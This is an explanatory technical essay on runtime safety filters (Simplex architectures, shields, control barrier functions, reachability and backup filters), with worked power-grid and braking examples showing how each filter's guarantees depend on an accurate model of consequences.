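# Runtime safety filters where no trustworthy model of consequences exists

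## What a runtime safety filter does and what it must know

A runtime safety filter is a component between a decision maker and the world that passes, changes or blocks each proposed action while the system runs. The decision maker can be a human pilot, a conventional controller, a neural network or a software agent built on a language model. Engineers call the system being acted on the plant, which can be a power grid, a patient, a market or a file system. Safety filters were developed in control engineering for machines whose motion follows known equations, such as aircraft, spacecraft, cars and walking robots. Interest has since spread to settings where nobody has equations that accurate, including living bodies, markets and AI agents with internet access.

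Runtime safety filters are attractive because engineers have to prove little about the controller. Commercial aviation requires evidence that any dangerous failure will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can rarely produce such evidence for a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the filter as a way to avoid this problem. Engineers verify the filter, which is usually much simpler than the controller, and its guarantee then holds for any controller they put behind it, including later versions. The paper adds that a filter should increase confidence in a system and should not excuse a lack of confidence in the controller.

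### Monitor, intervention rule and fallback

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the main families of filter and finds the same three parts in all of them. A monitor decides whether a proposed action is safe. An intervention rule determines what the plant receives when the action fails that test. A fallback is the action or controller that can take over, such as full braking in a car. Some intervention rules switch to the fallback. Others, such as those in filters based on control barrier functions, look for the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Switching leaves the controller more freedom in principle, but it can produce jerky motion when the controller keeps proposing actions that fail the test.

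The monitor has a harder job than spotting harm. The states that count as harm form the failure set; for a car approaching a wall, these are the states in which it has hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, which has hit nothing yet and cannot avoid doing so. The safe set is therefore smaller than "everything outside the failure set". It contains only the states from which some course of action still avoids failure. For a car at distance d, closing at speed v, with a maximum braking deceleration a, the condition is

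v² ≤ 2ad.

If a = 8 m/s² and v = 20 m/s, the car needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose it is 26 metres from the obstacle and the controller proposes to hold its speed for another tenth of a second. The car is safe now and would hit nothing during that time, but it would then have only 24 metres left and still need 25 to stop. The monitor therefore has to refuse the action more than a second before any collision.

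Hsu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. Here x is the current state, u is the proposed action, d is whatever the model cannot predict (wind, wear, its own errors), and F(x, u, d) is the state that follows. The monitor passes u only if x is not a failure and, for every d in an assumed range D, F(x, u, d) is a state from which the fallback can keep the plant safe indefinitely. Whenever the fallback's own action passes this test, every action the intervention rule sends out passes it too.

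The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the fallback works from the starting state. The filter allows a proposed action only if that action leads to another state from which the fallback works. Otherwise the filter runs the fallback, which by construction also keeps the system in such states. The fallback is therefore always available, even if it never runs.

The proof holds even if the fallback is clumsy. A clumsy fallback can rescue the system from fewer states, so the filter interrupts more often. But the proof does require the monitor to predict accurately whether the fallback will succeed. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) states this condition explicitly when it applies the same three-part scheme to AI systems that interact with people.

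### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of these parts was developed to make software upgrades safer. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes a method for introducing new control software into a plant without shutting it down, and demonstrates it on a deposition process used in making semiconductors. Lui Sha, one of the paper's four authors, published a more general account, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", in 2001. Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008), written under Sha, summarises the idea as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

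Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast program rearranges the list, and the system checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program runs instead, so the output is always correct. In control, there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's answer is to check only that the command keeps the system within the region of states the simple controller can handle. The filter rejects any command that might lead out of that region and accepts the rest without establishing that they are correct.

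*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes three parts: an advanced controller chosen for performance, a baseline controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance. In the version that tests each command before release, one cycle runs as follows.

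1. The decision module reads the state of the plant and the advanced controller's command.
2. Using a model of the plant, it predicts the state at the end of the next update period.
3. If the baseline controller can keep the plant safe from that predicted state, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the baseline controller's command goes out in its place.
5. The advanced controller regains control once its commands pass again or, in stricter designs, once the plant meets a separate release condition.

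The switch works because it happens one period early. When the filter rejects a command, the plant is still in a state from which the baseline controller can recover it, because the previous check ensured this. If the filter waited until the plant had left the set of recoverable states, the baseline controller might be unable to bring it back.

The filter's usefulness depends on where engineers draw the boundary of the recoverable region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that overestimating this region is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the decision module switch away from the advanced controller sooner than necessary. They computed recoverable regions for several baseline controllers beforehand and assembled the relevant region while the robot drove. In simulation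 and on a physical robot, the filter kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the control period. The check therefore adds little computation at run time, at least on a small wheeled robot, and most of the effort goes into the analysis beforehand.

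Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller runs new, complex software, and its secondary controller is based on control laws used on the 747 for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

A purer example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which went into service on F-16 fighters in late 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began, and compares it with a terrain map plus a buffer. When the path touches the buffer, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. Hobbs and colleagues recount a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered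 it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers of that system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". A filter can err by a miss, letting a harmful action through, or by a false block, stopping a harmless one. The ranking makes sense because pilots may respond to false blocks by turning the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, the designers did not count a recovery as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

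### Four things a filter needs

To build a working filter, a developer has to supply the current state, a set of constraints, a model of the dynamics and a backup controller. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) presents a software kit that takes these four inputs for a Simplex filter. The rest of the code is generic.

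The filter gets the current state from sensors, and most of the theory assumes that they measure all of it correctly. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that when they do not, filters based on control barrier functions need stronger variants that tolerate measurement error to keep their guarantee. The model of consequences predicts which state follows from a given state and action. It only needs to describe the plant variables on which the safety test depends.

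The failure set must be defined by a condition that a computer can evaluate. Such a condition is easy to write for "never come within 30 metres of the lead aircraft" but not for "do not harm the customer".

The filter needs a fallback that works from the plant's actual state. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned predictive models, observes that runtime assurance requires a backup and a condition for switching to it, not just an alarm. Whether stopping is a safe fallback depends on the plant. A car can usually brake to a halt and stay there, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air and needs another fallback, such as a circle it can fly safely. The fallback also has to run on time and be isolated from faults in the software it replaces. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, notes that one bad sensor, model or clock can invalidate both the permission check and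 the fallback, so the two safeguards may fail together.

### A power-grid example

A small calculation shows the four working together. An electricity grid in Europe runs at a nominal 50 Hz. When generators supply less power than customers draw, the spinning machines make up the difference from their own rotation and slow down, and the frequency drops at the rate

f₀·ΔP/(2H).

Here f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP is the power deficit as a fraction of the generators' rated power, and H is the inertia, the number of seconds the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply that rated power. With f₀ = 50 Hz and H = 4 s, the frequency falls by 6.25·ΔP Hz each second. Let the failure set be every frequency below 49.5 Hz, and the fallback be a reserve that restores the balance one second after a deficit opens.

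The grid is at 49.9 Hz, with supply and demand in balance, and an automated dispatcher proposes to disconnect a power station that provides 6% of rated power. Over one second the frequency would fall by 6.25 × 0.06 = 0.375 Hz, to 49.525 Hz, where the reserve would hold it, so the filter permits the action. If the station provided 15%, the frequency would fall by about 0.94 Hz, to roughly 48.96 Hz, and the filter would keep the station connected. The largest deficit the filter would permit at 49.9 Hz is 6.4%.

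Whether the filter permits an action depends as much on the current state as on the action itself. Once the first station is offline and the frequency has settled at 49.525 Hz, the filter rejects a request to disconnect another 6%, because that would bring the frequency down to 49.15 Hz.

The calculation simplifies in two ways. It leaves out damping, the tendency of some loads to draw less power as the frequency falls, which would slow the decline and so makes the filter slightly too cautious. It also assumes that the reserve arrives in full at exactly one second, and that assumption can err in the dangerous direction. With only 0.025 Hz to spare, a modest error in any of the four ingredients turns the permitted 6% action into a miss:

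| Ingredient in error | The filter uses | The truth | Lowest frequency reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 49.525 Hz |
| Current state | 49.90 Hz | 49.85 Hz | 49.475 Hz |
| Model (inertia) | 4 s | 3 s | 49.40 Hz |
| Fallback (delay of the reserve) | 1 s | 1.5 s | 49.34 Hz |
| Failure set (lower limit) | 49.5 Hz | 49.6 Hz | 49.525 Hz, already harmful |

Power company employees have taken part in research on such filters. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents a Simplex design with a proof of correctness, and two of the researchers worked in the smart-grid group of the utility Commonwealth Edison.

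### What makes a model trustworthy

Every real plant departs from its model. Hobbs and colleagues write that a significant departure invalidates safety guarantees derived from the model. The usual remedy is to bound the error and plan for the worst case within that bound. If the grid's operators know only that inertia lies between 3 and 5 seconds, the filter can use 3 seconds in its calculations. The calculated frequency drop for the 6% action is then 0.5 Hz, so the action fails the filter's check, and the largest permitted deficit falls from 6.4% to 4.8%. The uncertainty makes the filter more restrictive but no less safe, provided the true inertia lies within the assumed range.

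From here on, a model of consequences is "trustworthy" if its errors have a bound and someone has checked that bound where the filter operates.

A bound by itself is easy to state. Hsu and colleagues mention an "agnostic" model in which any state may follow any action. No observation could contradict this model, but a filter that used it could never approve anything. The bound has to be tight enough to permit some actions, and justifying that tightness requires evidence.

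The evidence must also come from the conditions in which the filter will operate. Grid operators who measure inertia on a winter evening, when heavy turbines are turning, learn little about inertia at noon in summer, when solar panels with no rotating mass supply much of the power. Damage can also move a plant out of its tested range. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical fault may change the dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Engineers try to manage this by stating an operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, behaviour of others nearby) under which the guarantee applies.

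Adjusting the numbers cannot fix every error. If the grid model omits the possibility that one station's loss trips a second, no choice of H will add it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better calibration cannot recover a hazard the model does not represent.

For a car or an aircraft, engineers can get the equations from physics and the bounds from testing. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) advises engineers to choose a method largely by whether they can write down the dynamics and how many variables the state has. For a system they can run but whose dynamics they can't write down, it recommends reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which states are recoverable. That still requires a simulator or a system where errors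 are tolerable, and Hsu and colleagues caution that filters built on such learned functions carry no guarantee of their own. For a patient, a market or the open internet, engineers often have neither equations of known accuracy nor a harmless place to practise, so a filter needs some other basis.

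## Shields, barrier functions and look-ahead filters under known dynamics

Even with a trustworthy model, the safe set is hard to compute, because no computer can try every course of action from every state. Engineers deal with this in four main ways. Shields work through a finite list of states. Control barrier functions replace the search with a limit on how fast the plant may approach danger. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set on a grid, and predictive and backup filters simulate an escape route while the system runs.

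### Shields as games

A shield is a filter that lists the permitted actions in each state of a finite model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute that list by solving a game between the shield and the plant. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw between 0 and 1. A learning program operates the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

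The designers write these rules as a specification and what they know about the plant as an abstraction, a coarse finite model that lists what can happen next, without probabilities. For the tank, the abstraction contains little more than the two flow ranges. Combining it with the specification gives a game with 602 states. In each round, the plant produces any reading the abstraction allows, and the shield then chooses an action. The shield loses if the game reaches a state that violates the specification.

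To solve the game, a computer starts with the set W₀ of all states that satisfy the specification and repeats one step:

W₍ₖ₊₁₎ = the states in Wₖ from which, whatever the next reading, some action leads to a state in Wₖ.

Each repetition removes the states from which the plant could force a violation a little further ahead. Because the number of states is finite, the sets eventually stop shrinking. The remaining set, W, is the safe set, and at run time the shield permits exactly the actions that lead to a state in W.

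For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. At 2 litres per second with nobody drawing water, that adds 6 litres, which would take a tank at 93 litres to the top of the permitted range. Near the bottom, the shield forces the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. Both limits were derived by the backward calculation rather than written into the rules.

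Engineers can put a shield before the controller, where it lists the permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces forbidden ones. A shield placed after the controller also works with a finished controller that was not designed for it. This shield has to stay in place after training, because a learner whose bad choices never reach the plant may keep making them.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, they construct a plant consistent with the abstraction and all observations so far, in which the action would carry some chance of a violation whatever the controller did next. A less strict shield would therefore have to rely on knowledge that the abstraction does not contain. The correctness proof holds only while the plant behaves as the abstraction allows. The game counts any reading that the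 abstraction rules out as a win for the shield, since no shield can plan for behaviour outside its model. The proof therefore doesn't cover a case where someone connects a hose that delivers 3 litres per second, which is more than the abstraction allows, and the tank may overflow.

### Shields for plants where some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to failure, however unlikely, and in many controlled systems this blocks nearly every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and action alone determine the probability of each next state.

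Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let A(s) be the actions available in s. The worst-case probability of reaching the failure set within n steps follows from a recursion. If s is a failure, Vₙ(s) = 1. Otherwise V₀(s) = 0 and

Vₙ(s) = max over a in A(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. If A(s) contains every action, V is the risk under the worst controller anyone could attach. If A(s) contains only the actions a shield permits, V is the worst risk that the shield still allows. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the risk when the controller makes the safest choice at every later step.

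Jansen and colleagues score each action by its minimum risk, which is the risk that remains if everything afterwards goes as safely as possible. They permit an action when δ times its score is no greater than the score of the safest action available. The shield permits only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0. They mention the worst-case score with a fixed limit as a stricter alternative, but warn that it may leave the controller with no permitted action.

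*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows a drawback of the optimistic score with a small example. The example is like a journey in three stages. In each of the first two, the controller can choose a safe route or a shortcut that fails 10% of the time. The last stage fails 10% of the time regardless. The journey therefore fails 10% of the time with no shortcuts, 19% with one and 27.1% with two. If the limit is 20%, one shortcut is acceptable but two are not. A δ-shield makes the same comparison at both shortcuts, 19% against 10%, so it permits both if δ is below about 0.53 and neither if δ is higher. To respect the limit and still allow one shortcut, a shield has to keep a record of what the controller has already done.

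Heck and colleagues prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are plants for which no shield can both enforce the limit and avoid interfering with controllers that already meet it. In their proof, the plant goes left or right with equal probability, and on each side one action is safe and another certainly fails. Suppose the limit is 50%. A controller that takes the failing action on only one side meets the limit, while one that takes it on both sides always fails. If the plant goes left, the shield cannot distinguish a controller that fails only there from one that always fails, because they differ only in what they would do on the right. The shield must therefore either interfere with an acceptable controller or let through the one that always fails. With a limit of zero, this conflict disappears, and the classical shield is both safe and as permissive as possible.

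Heck and colleagues avoid this by settling for a shield that cannot be loosened further without exceeding the risk limit. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and add decisions from a log one at a time. After each addition they recompute the worst-case recursion, and they keep the decision only if the total risk stays within the limit. One of their tests is a power-management problem in which a greedy controller has a 47.9% chance of failure and the limit is 5%. The classical shield cut the risk to zero but permitted only 77.1% of actions. A variant of the δ-shield permitted every action and left the risk at 47.9%. The new shield permitted 84.8% of actions and held the risk at 5.0%.

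Jansen and colleagues found that a probabilistic shield can help a learner, but that a short look-ahead limits how much. They trained a program to play Pac-Man, in which a character collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it, and modelled the ghosts from observations in small mazes. They left the dots out of the safety model, which shrank it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² in one maze, and limited the shield's look-ahead to ten steps. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the program never won with or without the shield, although its average score rose from −129 to 340. Ten steps were too few to keep the character from being surrounded. The researchers chose a short look-ahead partly because errors in a learned model accumulate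 with every step, so a longer one would have been less reliable as well as slower.

### Control barrier functions

A finite list of states suits a maze better than an aircraft, whose speed and position vary continuously. For such plants, engineers often write the dynamics as

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state, x′ its rate of change, u the input, f(x) the motion without any input and g(x) the effect of the input. They then look for a control barrier function h, which is non-negative on a safe region and negative outside it. The filter requires every input to satisfy

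∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x).

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The plant may approach the boundary quickly when h is large, but the permitted speed falls as h shrinks and reaches zero at the boundary, where h is zero. If the condition holds at every moment, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

Many inputs may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the controller's proposal u_des:

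minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to the barrier condition.

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function subject to linear constraints, and computers solve small ones in milliseconds. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the version with one constraint does not need a solver. If the proposal satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. If it falls short by r, the filter adds r·b/‖b‖², where b = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) is the direction in which the input raises h fastest.

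In the power-grid example, let h be the frequency minus 49.5 Hz and let the input be the power deficit ΔP. With the same grid figures as before, h changes by −6.25·ΔP each second. If α = 1 per second, the condition becomes

6.25·ΔP ≤ h.

At 49.9 Hz, h = 0.4, so the largest permitted deficit is 0.4/6.25 = 0.064, or 6.4%. The one-second look-ahead gave the same limit because 1/α happens to equal the reserve's delay.

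A moment later the two filters differ. The look-ahead filter accepts a 6% deficit for a full second, until the reserve arrives. The barrier condition permits a smaller deficit as the frequency falls, only 3.2% at 49.7 Hz, so a constant 6% deficit would break it after about 0.07 seconds. The barrier filter therefore needs something it can adjust continuously, such as a battery. If it can only allow or refuse a station's disconnection, satisfying the condition at the moment of the decision does not ensure that it holds afterwards.

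Choosing h is the difficult part. For the car approaching a wall, the obvious choice is the distance d. But d changes at the rate −v, where v is the speed, and the brakes do not appear in that expression. The condition then either holds already or has no solution. A better choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop,

h = d − v²/(2a),

where a is the maximum braking deceleration. If u is the car's acceleration, the condition becomes u ≤ a(αh/v − 1). With a = 8 m/s², v = 20 m/s and α = 1 per second, a car 45 metres from the wall may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 35 metres it must brake at 4 m/s² if it is still travelling at 20 m/s, and at 25 metres it must brake fully. The filter thus slows the car gradually, where a switching filter would wait and then brake hard. Full braking always satisfies the condition inside the safe region, so the quadratic program always has a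 solution.

For more complicated plants, engineers have to prove that a solution exists. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, point out that the safety condition can conflict with actuator limits, leaving the program without a solution. For linear plants with linear safety limits, they derive tests that identify regions where a solution always exists, and illustrate them on an aircraft model. No comparable method works for nonlinear plants in general.

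A filter can also keep a plant safe while preventing it from doing its job. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a controller that always brings the plant to its target may no longer do so once a barrier filter is added. The filter can create new resting points, some of which attract the plant. For example, a robot whose goal lies directly behind an obstacle may come to rest in front of the obstacle. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also lists endless cycles and unbounded paths as possible side effects. None of these violates the safety guarantee, which covers only staying out of the failure set.

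### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A barrier function begins as a designer's guess. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the answer from the model instead. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from state x to the failure set, counted as negative inside it. The value function V(x) is the closest the plant will ever come to failure if the controller does everything it can to stay away and the disturbances do everything they can to push it in:

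V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest ℓ along the resulting path.

If V(x) is positive, some way of steering keeps the plant out of the failure set against every disturbance in the model. If it is negative, the disturbances can force a failure whatever the controller does. In discrete time, with F(x, u, d) as the next state under input u and disturbance d, the value function satisfies

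V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over d, of V(F(x, u, d)) }.

In the recursion, the closest approach is either happening now or still to come. This is the same game as the shield's, but with a distance instead of a yes or no, and its continuous-time version is a partial differential equation. The solution also provides a fallback, the input that achieves the maximum. The filter lets the controller act freely as long as V stays positive at the next state under every disturbance, and otherwise applies the fallback.

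For the car, the best action is full braking, which gives a closest approach of d − v²/(2a). This is the barrier function from the previous example, so the designer's guess was exact. Hobbs and colleagues call the region where V is non-negative the viability kernel, the largest safe set any controller could achieve. A filter built on it never intervenes earlier than necessary under the model.

Computing V becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Few plants have a formula for V, so a computer usually stores its value at every point of a grid and repeats the recursion until the values settle. With 100 grid points per variable, a plant with four variables needs 100 million values, which fit on a laptop. Six variables need a trillion. An eight-variable car model needs 10¹⁶, or about 80 petabytes at eight bytes each, and a 16-variable aircraft model needs 10³². Kim, Menon and colleagues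 (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, call the method rigorous but too computationally demanding for high-dimensional nonlinear plants in real time. They use it as a benchmark, computing the exact safe set for a four-variable robot to measure how much of it less demanding filters recover. Some researchers avoid the grid by training neural networks to approximate V, but they usually lose the guarantee.

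### Filters that simulate the escape route

A filter does not need the whole safe set if it can find one escape route from the state it is in. Predictive filters search for that route by optimisation. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, built one for a miniature racing car. At each time step, the filter plans a sequence of N inputs that satisfies these conditions:

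- The planned states follow the model from the car's current state.
- Every state stays on the track and every input stays within the car's limits.
- The last state lies in a terminal set, a small region in which a simple controller is known to keep the car safe indefinitely.

Among such plans, the filter chooses the one whose first input is closest to the driver's command, applies that input and plans again. A safe command goes through unchanged because at least one such plan begins with it.

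The terminal set here consists of states close to the centre line from which a simple controller can follow the track. If a plan exists now and the car moves as the model predicts, a plan will also exist at the next step. The filter can form it by dropping the first input of the current plan and appending one step of the simple controller, which keeps the car in the terminal set. Most of the preparatory work goes into constructing this set. A longer plan makes up for a small terminal set but takes longer to compute. Tearle and colleagues tested the filter on a physical car with human drivers and with a neural network trained by imitation.

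A predictive filter of this kind guarantees only that the controlled system stays within its limits. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint for tasks such as lane keeping, where a car that weaves from edge to edge would be within its limits but unacceptable. Each plan must stray less from a reference path than the last, so the car converges on the path whatever the driver or learning program proposes.

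Backup filters avoid the optimisation by fixing a fallback manoeuvre in advance. Kim and colleagues compare three of them. Model predictive shielding simulates the controller for one update interval, then the fallback. It accepts the controller's action if the simulated path avoids failure and ends in a terminal set. Gatekeeper runs the same test for many switching times and accepts the action if any of them passes. Backup barrier functions define h as the smallest safety margin along the simulated fallback path, then solve a quadratic program. This h resembles the Hamilton–Jacobi value function but uses one fixed manoeuvre instead of the best possible one, so it can only underestimate the safe set.

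The researchers tested the filters in two simulations. In one, a robot had to travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a side pocket. In the other, a car drove along a clear lane with a moving vehicle in the next lane, and the fallback was to move to an empty lane beyond that one. The results are averages over five trials.

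| Filter | Hallway: time controller kept control | Hallway: goal reached | Highway: time controller kept control | Computing time, hallway / highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 / 3.6 ms |

In the hallway, the two less permissive filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle came near, so it stayed safe but never reached its destination. On the highway, they caused unnecessary lane changes. Both filters check whether the fallback would work if it took over almost immediately, even when carrying on for a few seconds would be safe and would make the fallback easier. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and judging by the table, the difference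 can be large. Running its simulations in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time in the hallway to 1.3 milliseconds.

To allow this extra freedom, gatekeeper has to predict both what the controller will do over the next six or ten seconds and how the plant will respond. Predicting the controller is easy when it is a short formula, as it was in the hallway. When the controller is a person or a large neural network with changing goals, the filter may have no reliable way to simulate it. There may also be no working fallback before the planned switch, so a wrong prediction can leave the plant with no way to stay safe.

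### Black-Box Simplex

In the original Simplex architecture, engineers have to verify the fallback controller before deployment. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. When the advanced controller proposes a command, an unverified baseline controller adds a series of escape commands after it. The decision module simulates the full sequence. If the plant stays within its limits throughout, and would remain there if the last command continued forever, the module replaces the stored sequence with the new one. If the test fails or takes too long, the module keeps the old sequence. In both cases, the plant receives the next command from the stored sequence.

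Every stored sequence has passed the test, so the plant always has a safe plan, even if both controllers produce bad outputs. The proof requires a correct decision module, an accurate model and a safe initial sequence. A poor baseline controller does not invalidate the proof, but it fails the test more often, so the advanced controller loses control more often.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying toward each other across a circle. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and extended from two aircraft to many. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were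 safe but kept a separation of 5,342 feet, while the filter allowed 1,600 feet and so disturbed the flight paths less. With fifteen aircraft, the system had 240 state variables, far too many for a grid-based method, and the filter kept a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet.

Computing speed limits how far ahead a filter can simulate. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated fifteen in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each within a two-second control period. Without parallel processors, a longer check would not finish in time, and the aircraft would continue on the stored sequence.

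### What the guarantees are conditional on

All these filters depend on the model, but they use it at different points.

| Construction | Computing the safe set | Checking the action | Verifying the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Solves the game on the abstraction beforehand | Looks up the next state | The game's solution supplies a safe action in every safe state |
| Probabilistic shield | Computes the risk from every state beforehand | Weighs the risks of the possible next states | The same calculation supplies the least risky action |
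| Control barrier function | Designer proves that the plant can stay where h ≥ 0 | Predicts the rate of change of h | No separate fallback; the proof must show that a permitted input always exists |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Computes V on a grid beforehand | Predicts V at the next state | The same calculation supplies the best input |
| Predictive filter | Terminal set only | Plans a path from the current state | Verifies the terminal controller beforehand and the rest of the plan at run time |
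| Backup filter | Terminal set only | Simulates the action and then the fallback | The same simulation, plus the terminal set |
| Black-Box Simplex | Not needed | Simulates the proposed sequence | Stores the last sequence that passed |

The common guarantee is that no proposal from the controller can bring the plant to failure if the plant starts in a safe state and behaves as the model allows. The shields of Heck and colleagues instead guarantee a limit on the probability of failure. The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues can make failures much rarer but guarantees no such limit.

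The guarantees require correct measurements, timely calculation and actuators that carry out the filter's commands. A computer also checks a continuous path only at separate points. Backup barrier functions, for example, impose their condition at a finite number of moments along the simulated fallback, so a violation could occur between them. Engineers can address these problems with testing, faster hardware and safety margins.

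The requirement for an accurate model is harder to meet. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider it too demanding, since traditional control theory needs an accurate model too. That is reasonable for an F-16, whose equations they took from a textbook. Heck and colleagues likewise assume full knowledge of the Markov decision process, so their 5.0% refers to risk under the model's probabilities. If the real probabilities differ, the real risk may differ too, and the shield will not detect the difference.

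The effect of a model error depends on its kind. Suppose the grid's true inertia is 3 seconds, but a barrier filter that can adjust the deficit continuously is set for 4. The frequency approaches 49.5 Hz a third faster than planned but never crosses it, because the filter keeps measuring the frequency and reducing the permitted deficit. Under the same error, the one-second look-ahead filter, which relies on a single prediction, let the frequency fall to 49.40 Hz. Now suppose the inertia is right but a small station has tripped unnoticed, adding a hidden deficit of 1%. If the controller uses its full allowance from 49.9 Hz, the frequency drops below 49.5 Hz after about two seconds and settles near 49.44 Hz, even though the filter's calculations show the barrier condition holding at every moment.

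## Why a model of consequences can be untrustworthy, and the dispute over building one

The unnoticed station trip in the last example is one of at least six kinds of problem that can make a model of consequences untrustworthy, and more data fixes only some of them.

### What more data can cure

Sometimes the model omits a variable that matters. If that variable stayed constant while engineers collected their data, the data won't show its effect, however much they collected. They can learn the effect from data only after someone suspects the variable matters and records it while it changes.

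Hidden state is a measurement problem. The model includes the variable, but the filter has no measurement of its current value. Old records give at most the variable's usual range, so fixing this requires a new sensor.

Some harms are too rare to appear in the data. More data would solve this in principle, but often not enough can be collected in practice. If a harm has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is roughly 5%. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles has a 37% chance of passing that test, and 95% confidence takes about three million miles. For aviation's limit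 of one dangerous failure in a billion flight hours, the same rule requires three billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to fly that long.

Delayed effects show up in long records if someone can work out which earlier action caused them, but the filter has to decide before the effect appears. If a weekly treatment does damage that shows after twelve weeks, the patient has taken at least eleven more doses by then. The filter therefore needs to predict effects beyond the delay, and prediction errors tend to grow with every step.

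People and programs may also react to the action or to the filter. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. The million test miles would then no longer be representative of real traffic. New data helps until people or programs adapt again, and in markets they can react to the prediction itself.

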